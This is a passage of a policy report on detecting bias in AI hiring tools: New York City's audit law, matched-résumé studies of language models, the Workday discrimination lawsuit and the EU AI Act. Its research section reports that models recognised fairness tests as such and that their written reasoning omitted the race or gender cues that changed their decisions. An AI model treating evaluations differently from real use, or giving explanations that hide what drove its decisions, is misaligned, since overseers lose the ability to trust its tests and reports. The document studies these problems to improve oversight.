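Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, then took over as the agency's commissioner around the start of 2026. By November, the agency had more money and staff and was enforcing the law more aggressively across its whole remit, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI stresses using existing laws. That could lead to more checks on hiring tools, but the extra staff may instead work on the many other consumer and labour laws the agency enforces.

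Local Law 25 of 2026 also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would create an AI oversight office within DCWP, with an online complaint portal. The bill was still in committee in June. The portal would handle violations of consumer protection law, so it might not cover a rejected job applicant. It would also again depend on people noticing a problem.

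None of these steps changes who is covered or what an audit must measure. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the current definition and calculations took effect on 5 July 2023.

### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, employers did not have to publish anything about how their screening tools treated different groups. The first audits were flawed, but they gave researchers, journalists and rival vendors something to examine. One specialist quoted in *Auditing Work* compared the law to a first pancake, without which "none of the other pancakes would be better".

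Some evidence suggests that the law changed behaviour. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and adopt broader safeguards, such as better data management and staff training. Five of the first 19 audits that researchers found came from vendors, although the law places no duty on them. A vendor that expects customers to ask for an audit has a reason to test its product before selling it and to fix a poor result. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though it used them elsewhere. Other employers also avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

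This evidence is encouraging but modest. The auditors are describing the benefits of services they sell, and a client that writes better documentation hasn't necessarily made its tool fairer. It is also unclear whether applicants gain when an employer drops a tool, because recruiters can be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish how often their recruiters select people from each group.

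Defenders can also argue that light requirements were the only realistic start. On this view, a fixed minimum ratio might have led employers to adjust scores until they passed, and a broader definition would have cost small companies money for little benefit. These are reasonable arguments for limiting how many tools need an audit, but they don't justify letting employers decide in private whether their own tools need one.

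The city could keep its narrow definition and still require every employer to register the screening tools it uses and explain in a sentence why any of them is exempt. Registration would cost far less than an audit. DCWP could then compare employers that use the same product and ask why one considers it covered and another doesn't.

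## Experiments that send matched résumés to hiring models

New York's audits normally use records of real applicants, but researchers can also test a hiring model with résumés they write themselves. They give the model two résumés that differ in one respect, usually the name, and compare the results. Economists first used this method on human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, fictitious applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

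### How the method works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models with about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs. For each posting they created four pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to call that person. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

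Most pairs get the same answer twice, which gives no evidence that the name matters. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It said yes to only the White candidate in 953 of them and to only the Black candidate in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

If names made no difference, about 698 pairs would go each way, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40.

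The two résumés in a matched pair list identical experience, so a consistent difference in results must come from the name. An impact ratio can't isolate a cause this way, because the groups that apply may differ in experience.

The method also needs fewer cases, and testers can create them instead of waiting for people to apply. Suppose a model gives different answers in 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. By the same standards as the earlier sample-size example, detecting a gap of two percentage points takes

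n = 2.8² × 0.058 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

pairs. An auditor comparing selection rates of around 50% among real applicants would need about 9,800 people in each group.

A matched-résumé test isolates one cause of disparity, so it will miss others. If a tool marks down everyone with a gap in employment, and Black applicants have more such gaps, it will reject them at a higher rate. A matched pair won't reveal this because both candidates have the same work history, but comparing selection rates by race would. The method also doesn't suit tools that never read a résumé, such as the pymetrics games.

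### Why the studies disagree

Early tests of language models gave conflicting results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) examined three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Using more than 500 résumés from nine occupations, the study found that the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%. These percentages show how often the models were biased, not how large the bias was. The result also depended on how the researchers matched names by how common they are. One method put White names ahead in most tests, and another put Black names ahead.

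In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) proposed using matched applications to audit hiring models and found moderate disparities. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that these disparities favoured women and minorities.

The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 14 models in Gao and colleagues' study, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. The newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to three percentage points, and most also favoured women. Among the OpenAI models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and a 2026 model showed no detectable gap. However, the study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

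Results also depend on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. On average, every model suggested 1% to 3% more for the male versions. Part of this gap came from wording, because the researchers had given men adjectives such as "decisive" and women adjectives such as "empathetic". When they used the same wording for both on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. A model could therefore invite more women to interviews but suggest lower pay for them, and a test of callbacks alone would miss the pay gap.

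Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. None showed a demographic difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted biases of different sizes in the data. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. The models ranked the candidate listed first slightly higher, so position in the list seemed to matter at least as much as race or gender.

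These results suggest that the newest models have little bias when the prompt is simple and only the name changes. A regulator can't assume this holds for another version of the model, another question or another way of presenting the candidates.

### When company details bring the bias back

Employers add a company name, a location and a description of the workplace to their prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how such details affect hiring recommendations. Under a simple prompt with an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers kept the instruction but added details about Meta from its public careers pages, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with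 the same résumé. In one smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women, though usually by less.

The bias persisted after the researchers removed an obvious possible cause, the language about diversity on Meta's pages. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the bias, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

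A regulator that ran only the simple test would have passed all of these models. Many employers may use the same model, but each adds its own instructions, so a single test result can't cover them all. Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

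The study's prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and developers have since released newer models. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show that the problem has gone away.

Another weakness of the standard test is that models can recognise it. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had also ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical content rather than recognition of the test. Either way, such a test can't reveal a preference. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a bias test only 2% of the time.

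### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, and employers use similar models to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours text it wrote. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

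The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. After adjusting for text features that indicate quality, the researchers put GPT-4o's bias at 82%. This is the difference between two probabilities, so GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one about 9%. Models also chose their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the human version.

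To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists. Five candidates each had two versions of a résumé, one written by a human and one by a model, and the ten résumés competed for four interviews. Depending on the occupation, the model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview. The difference was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

Real shortlists may differ, because the simulation assumed that half of the résumés came from the same model that judged them. The main test also showed the models only the summaries, with no job description. GPT-4o preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3 to its own, so part of the effect may be a preference for machine-written text in general.

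An audit by race and sex would miss this harm if every group used chatbots equally often. The harm could also grow, because applicants who learn which model employers use have a reason to switch to it, which would put everyone else at a greater disadvantage.

The bias is easy to reduce. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 82% to 61%. Having two small models vote alongside GPT-4o cut the bias to 30%, but those weaker models cast two of the three votes and may judge candidates less well.

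### What a name and a prompt leave out

Names can suggest social class or foreignness as well as race, so a gap in results between two names may not be entirely due to race. Comparing groups can also miss a penalty that applies to all of them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name as a control. One model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whether male or female, while another scored a well-qualified candidate higher when it had one.

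Removing names doesn't prevent bias, because a résumé contains other clues to identity. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges. Models can infer identity from a résumé's prose even when it contains no personal details, according to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

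A bigger limit is that all these researchers tested language models directly, not the products that employers buy, which may add their own filters, scoring rules and instructions. Wilson and Caliskan pointed out in 2024 that most such products were closed to outside review. A vendor's terms of service can also forbid fake applicants or automated testing, so an outsider who tries either may lose access or face a lawsuit. Privacy International was able to test two recruitment platforms because it posted its own job listings on them.

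Products also change. An employer that passed a test with one model in 2024 may have a different one today without having chosen it.

### Do human reviewers catch the bias?

Employers often present human review as the safeguard. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without it, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). That figure may overstate the protection, since many of the employers the ICO spoke with probably had no meaningful human involvement.

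In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well reviewers do by asking 528 people recruited online to choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Two candidates were White men, two were men from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and participants who rejected him or her had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

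| AI advice | Share of advice favouring White candidates | Probability of choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no clear preference of their own, but they followed the AI's almost exactly. In some conditions, the AI's advice influenced even those who rated it as poor.

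The design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant choosing a weaker candidate, and no single choice looked wrong. People might have resisted the advice if another candidate had been clearly better, but hiring decisions are often between candidates of similar quality.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. The staff were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so having them check its advice was not an effective safeguard against discrimination. A fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but didn't eliminate it, according to the European Commission (2025).

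Evidence from real recruiting is more favourable. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters ignored the AI and searched for themselves, and 0.85 when they looked at the recommendations and then searched further.

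Unlike participants in the online experiment, these recruiters could look beyond the AI's list. But they also chose which jobs to use it for, so those jobs may have differed from the rest. The ratio doesn't adjust for qualifications either, so a figure closer to 1 doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better. The study supports giving reviewers time and other candidates to consider, but not treating their approval as proof that a tool is fair. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by researchers behind the online experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

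### What a regulator could require

Regulators could reasonably require matched-résumé tests before a screening product goes on sale. The developer would test the finished product, not just the underlying model, using several prompts and assessing candidates individually and in ranked lists. It would change the order of candidates, include résumés without names, and add versions rewritten by a chatbot. It would deliberately introduce a known bias to show that the test can detect one large enough to matter. The regulator could keep some of the test résumés secret and mix them with ordinary ones, so that the developer could not easily tune the product to them and the model could not easily respond to them differently.

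Each employer would then run a shorter test with its own job adverts and settings, and repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the instructions. The cost is modest, since 1,140 pairs require only 2,280 requests. Outside testers would need a legal right to run the same checks regardless of the terms of service.

Human reviewers are harder to test this way. At a minute per résumé, 2,280 résumés would take a recruiter 38 hours, and anyone reading that many would probably notice the pairs. An employer could instead record how often reviewers overrule the tool and for which groups. If reviewers almost never overrule it, the employer should judge the process by the tool's test results.

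## The lawsuit against Workday over automated job screening

Matched résumés can show how a model treats invented applicants, but not how an employer's software treated real ones. Companies hold the records of that screening, and in the United States a rejected applicant can sometimes get them by suing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. Almost four years later, no court has decided whether its software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

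### What a plaintiff needs before seeing any records

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other and subpoena outsiders. Even a company that has published no figures about its software may have to hand over internal records. But the plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. This check protects companies from expensive searches based on a hunch, but it is hard on job applicants because the records that would support their suspicion are the ones they are asking to see.

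In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had said too little about Workday's legal role and the practice that had harmed him, but she let him file a new one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The new complaint relied on what an applicant can see, mainly the number and timing of his rejections. One came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, according to *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*. He also alleged that Workday had trained its software on biased data. In July 2024 Lin found it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait.

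These clues would be weak proof. A simple rule set by the employer, such as a required licence, can also trigger a rejection at night. And if an applicant has a 2% chance of success each time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 13%, so a platform with millions of users will have many people with Mobley's record. But the clues only had to be good enough to start discovery. If the employer's system had held its emails until office hours, Mobley would have lost one of his best clues.

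### Suing the vendor instead of a hundred employers

Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, but ruled that it could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her reasoning that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The developer of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age would not be liable, because the employer would have chosen the criterion.

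The ruling decides only which claims Mobley may try to prove. It still matters for detecting hidden harm, because a vendor acting as an employer's agent can be sued directly, whereas New York City's audit law puts its duties on employers. Otherwise, someone rejected by 100 employers would need 100 lawsuits, each with too few applicants to reveal a pattern.

A ruling of 22 June 2026 allowed a second basis for claims against Workday, under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act did not protect people who live and apply for jobs outside California. Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the act could cover applicants across the country. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under the state's case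 law, Workday would also be responsible for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

The same ruling revived a claim by Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and asthma. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how software could detect either condition. Hughes then alleged that screening tools can pick up indirect signs, such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

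Workday calls the allegations false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", assess only job qualifications and undergo rigorous testing. The claim about hiring decisions bears directly on whether Workday acted as an agent. The claim about job qualifications is a weaker defence, because a tool can disadvantage a group without using age or race as an input, as the care-management algorithm did.

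### How a disparate-impact case works

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now concerns disparate impact, where motive is irrelevant. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work, a disparate impact case has up to three steps.

The applicant first has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disproportionate effect. Suppose a screening tool recommends 300 of 1,000 White applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67, and chance would almost never produce a gap that wide in groups of this size. The applicant must also show that the tool caused the gap, rather than, for example, a degree requirement the employer set.

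The employer then has a chance to justify the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and loses if it can't. It may succeed, for example, if the tool favours people who have used a particular accounting program and the job involves using that program from the first day.

Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the applicant identifies a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer equally well, and the employer refuses to adopt it. In this example, the alternative might be a short practical test that finds accountants who are just as capable and passes 270 of the Black applicants instead of 200.

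The Age Discrimination in Employment Act is easier on employers. They only need to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the applicant cannot win by pointing to a better alternative.

Workday argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this on 6 March 2026, though federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have read the law Workday's way. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the argument so weak that she suspects Workday of stalling, which seems unfair given those appeals court rulings. In July Lin refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could still end the age claims after years of work on them.

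### An invitation to everyone over 40

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim as a *collective action*. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. It includes them only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

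Workday objected that employers choose whether to switch on its AI features, that applicants differ in their qualifications, and that the invitation to join the lawsuit could reach hundreds of millions of people. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform in the period. Judge Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". At this stage, she was deciding only whether the applicants' claims were plausibly similar enough to hear together.

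She also accepted that overall statistics could prove an effect even if it varied between employers. Courts have accepted such statistics for national companies whose regions differ. But combined figures can hide or reverse a gap between older and younger applicants, as in the earlier two-job example, so an expert for either side would first have to compare the two groups within each job.

That summer, Lin extended the collective to people screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought in 2024. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to opt in, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 people opted in.

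### What discovery has and hasn't produced

Through the lawsuit, the plaintiffs have learned things that no applicant could have found out otherwise. Workday had to explain that its Candidate Skills Match feature compares each application with the job advert and tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In October 2025 it handed over a list of customers. The plaintiffs can now also distinguish many of the employers that had switched on the disputed features from those that had not.

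The plaintiffs have had much less success obtaining the two kinds of record that could best reveal discrimination. One is Workday's own bias tests, which magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled in May 2026 were protected by attorney-client privilege. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers conversations with lawyers, not computer code or facts. Beeler held that a lawyer's choice of what to test can reveal legal thinking, and Lin upheld the decision on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

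Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously while withholding the results from the people suing it. A company that cites favourable tests in its defence, though, may have to disclose the data behind them. A reasonable argument for the privilege is that companies may run tests they would otherwise avoid if the results can't be used against them. But Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias testing under their lawyers' direction to keep it privileged. If many follow that advice, outsiders will see fewer results, and the companies' own lawyers will decide what happens when a test finds a problem.

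The other missing record is the applicant data. Workday stores it, but under its contracts each customer owns its own data, and Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) reports that the ruling depended almost entirely on the wording of those contracts, and warns employers that they may have to produce the data themselves. Yet some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs have to assemble, one employer at a time, a dataset similar to the one the pymetrics researchers could get from a single vendor.

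Beeler ordered Workday to hand over federal filings about its own workforce because Workday uses the same tools to hire. The standard filing counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but it does not give their ages or show whom Workday's customers rejected.

Some of the delay was the plaintiffs' own doing. In January 2026, two days before a major deadline, Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that evidence from Workday strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had sent no subpoenas in the three months since receiving the customer list, and seemed not to have downloaded some of Workday's documents for months. The order also notes that Workday was still producing documents. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed the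 criticism and said the AARP Foundation, part of a large advocacy group for older Americans, might join them. A regulator with its own investigators would not depend on whether a few private law firms had enough staff.

### The motion to break up the collective

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to dissolve the age collective and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings and gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, had already reported that there would be a class-action hearing in March.

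Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If that is right, the plaintiffs do not yet have the comparison between age groups that their age claim requires. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to estimate age when deciding whom to notify. An expert could do the same, but only with records that include those years.

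Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence against the plaintiffs because it comes from people who joined a lawsuit after repeated rejections, rather than from all applicants, and most applications fail at any employer. Comparing the two groups of employers over time could provide a much better test. If older applicants fell further behind younger ones after employers switched on a feature, with no such change at employers that left it off, the feature would be a likely cause. That comparison needs the same missing data on age.

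If Workday wins, the 15,000 people could still sue separately, but few probably would, because a statistical expert costs about as much for one plaintiff as for thousands.

### Ten years from the first application

| Event | Date | Time since Mobley's first applications |
|---|---|---|
| First applications through Workday | 2017 | – |
| Complaint to the federal employment regulator, the EEOC | June 2021 | about 4 years |
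| EEOC dismisses the complaint | November 2022 | about 5 years |
| Lawsuit | February 2023 | about 6 years |
| Disparate-impact claims survive | July 2024 | about 7 years |
| Plaintiffs receive the customer list | October 2025 | about 8 years |
| Hearing on the class and the collective | March 2027 | about 10 years |

The dates of the EEOC complaint come from *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025), which puts the first applications in 2018, a year later than the court's order does. Federal law generally requires people to file a complaint with the EEOC before they sue, and that step alone took 17 months. Nobody has yet received compensation, and no court has ordered Workday to change anything.

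Employers kept hiring through Workday's platform during the lawsuit. The 1.1 billion rejections average roughly 20 million a month, although this figure includes employers that never used the AI features. Workday also gained two of the three disputed features through HiredScore while the case was pending. More than 11,500 organisations now use its software. Any harm to applicants would have grown throughout the lawsuit, and if the plaintiffs are wrong, Workday has spent almost four years under an accusation that a good dataset might have answered in weeks.

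### Federal retreat and new state laws

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 by opposing Workday's motion to dismiss. It cited its own guidance on assessing the effects of AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

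An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate impact claims. But hidden bias becomes harder to detect with less federal enforcement. A biased screening tool rarely leaves evidence of intent, so disparate impact is usually the only legal theory that fits. A federal agency can demand data from an employer without first persuading a judge that a rejected applicant's story is plausible. When agencies do less of this, detection depends more on the states and on individuals who suspect bias.

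Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. The ban covers the same kind of harm as disparate-impact law, but it is a state law, so the federal order does not affect it.

Since 1 October, a Connecticut law signed in May 2026 has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated tool. The law covers any score, ranking or recommendation that "meaningfully alters" an employment decision. Its definition is broader than New York City's, which depends on how much weight an employer gives the score. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will also have to disclose a tool's name and purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people, so applicants would at least know to ask about it.

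Connecticut also lets its human rights commission consider an employer's anti-bias testing, without guaranteeing that testing will protect the employer. An employer that wants credit for its tests has to show them to the commission, while the Workday privilege ruling gives employers a reason to keep tests confidential. Tests prepared for a regulator are much harder to keep from plaintiffs. Employers may run two sets of tests and disclose the better one, unless the state asks for both.

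### Lawsuits that never start

There has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, although surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use them. Experts cited in Claims Journal suggest this is because applicants often don't know an employer used AI and because such cases are complex. Mobley had an unusually long run of rejections and some revealing timestamps. Someone the same tool had wrongly rejected four times would lack that evidence, and a lawyer would probably turn the case down.

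Even if the case succeeds, the public may learn little from it. Bussing guesses that Workday wants to narrow the dispute and settle before the case produces law that would harm the business. A settlement could pay applicants and change the software years before a final judgment, but it usually wouldn't establish whether the tool had discriminated, and people who applied to Workday's other customers would learn nothing from it. A judge has to approve a class settlement, which generally puts its terms on the public record. Individual plaintiffs can settle in private, so breaking up the collective would also make it easier to keep the terms secret.

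In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, the case about scores from 0 to 5, Erin Kistler and her fellow plaintiff argue instead that Eightfold's reports on applicants fall under consumer-reporting law, which was written for credit and background checks. That law lets people see what a reporting company holds about them and dispute mistakes. If the argument succeeds, applicants could see their own files without first having to suspect discrimination or survive a motion to dismiss.

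One applicant's file could reveal a wrong job title or a missing qualification, but not a bias against older people. Applicants could pool their files to look for such bias, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are trying to do through subpoenas, and they could start within weeks of a rejection.

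## The European Union's AI Act: self-assessment, monitoring and incident reports

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law that covers hiring, education and medical devices, will require the developer of a hiring tool to check it before selling it, keep measuring how it performs and report serious incidents to a public authority. These duties will apply whether or not anyone sues, whereas Derek Mobley had to sue Workday before he could see any of its records.

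The duties for such "high-risk" systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). The signed text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### Which systems count as high-risk

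Programs that rank job applicants or score university applications are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment and admissions among its sensitive uses. Software that looks for tumours on scans is high-risk because it is a medical device. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that AI in a product is high-risk if EU safety law requires an outside body to check that product before sale.

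A tool with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, unless it profiles people. In the European Commission's examples, software that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a main input to the decision. The EU rule is broader than New York City's law, which lets an employer avoid an audit by giving the score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion. A developer that claims an exemption must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus reduced the amount of information required.

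One of the Commission's exemptions looks too generous. It covers software that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. If the software fails to recognise some foreign degrees, recruiters who search for graduates will never see the people who hold them, and those applicants will have no rejection to question.

In education, the high-risk class also includes AI used for grading and exam monitoring. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide final grades, but not a language app that pupils choose to use themselves. An AI tutor that leaves pupils knowing less, like the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial, could therefore fall outside the class.

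The Act bans some uses of AI. Since February 2025, nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job interviews. The ban is easier to enforce than a rule about accuracy, because an inspector only has to show that the software scores an emotion such as nervousness, not that it scores one group wrongly.

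### Checks before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. These include managing risks, examining data for bias, keeping technical records, making human oversight possible and reaching a suitable level of accuracy.

Developers of employment and education tools do this check themselves, with no outside body involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online edition of the Act. Under the procedure in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the developer verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

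An honest developer could do all of this and still miss an opaque harm. The duty to examine data for bias might have led someone to ask whether the US care-management algorithm should predict cost, but the company that chose cost would have answered the question itself.

A *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products, must check whether the tumour software meets the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment. Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the developer's choices, but there may not be enough of them to examine every recruitment tool as well. The Commission can extend outside checks to employment and education after considering how well self-assessment works and how much capacity notified bodies have. It will need evidence of faults that self-assessment missed, which developers' own paperwork is unlikely to contain.

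| | Applicant-ranking tool | University admissions tool | Tumour-detection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it before sale | The developer | The developer | A notified body |
| Must the deployer assess its effect on rights? | Only public bodies and private providers of public services | Yes at public universities, and probably at many private ones | No |
| Incidents to report under the Act | All serious incidents | All serious incidents | Only breaches of fundamental-rights law; device law covers injuries and deaths |
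| Start of the high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What deployers must assess

The second row of the table covers the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before they first use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The deployer sends the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces the Act.

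A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to reject far more people is exempt. Colorado's original AI law would have required impact assessments from private employers too. Private schools and clinics may have to do the EU assessment, because the European Commission's *Recital 96* includes education and healthcare among the public services that private organisations can provide. The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a hospital does not have to assess the tumour software. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may demand more than the Act's minimum.

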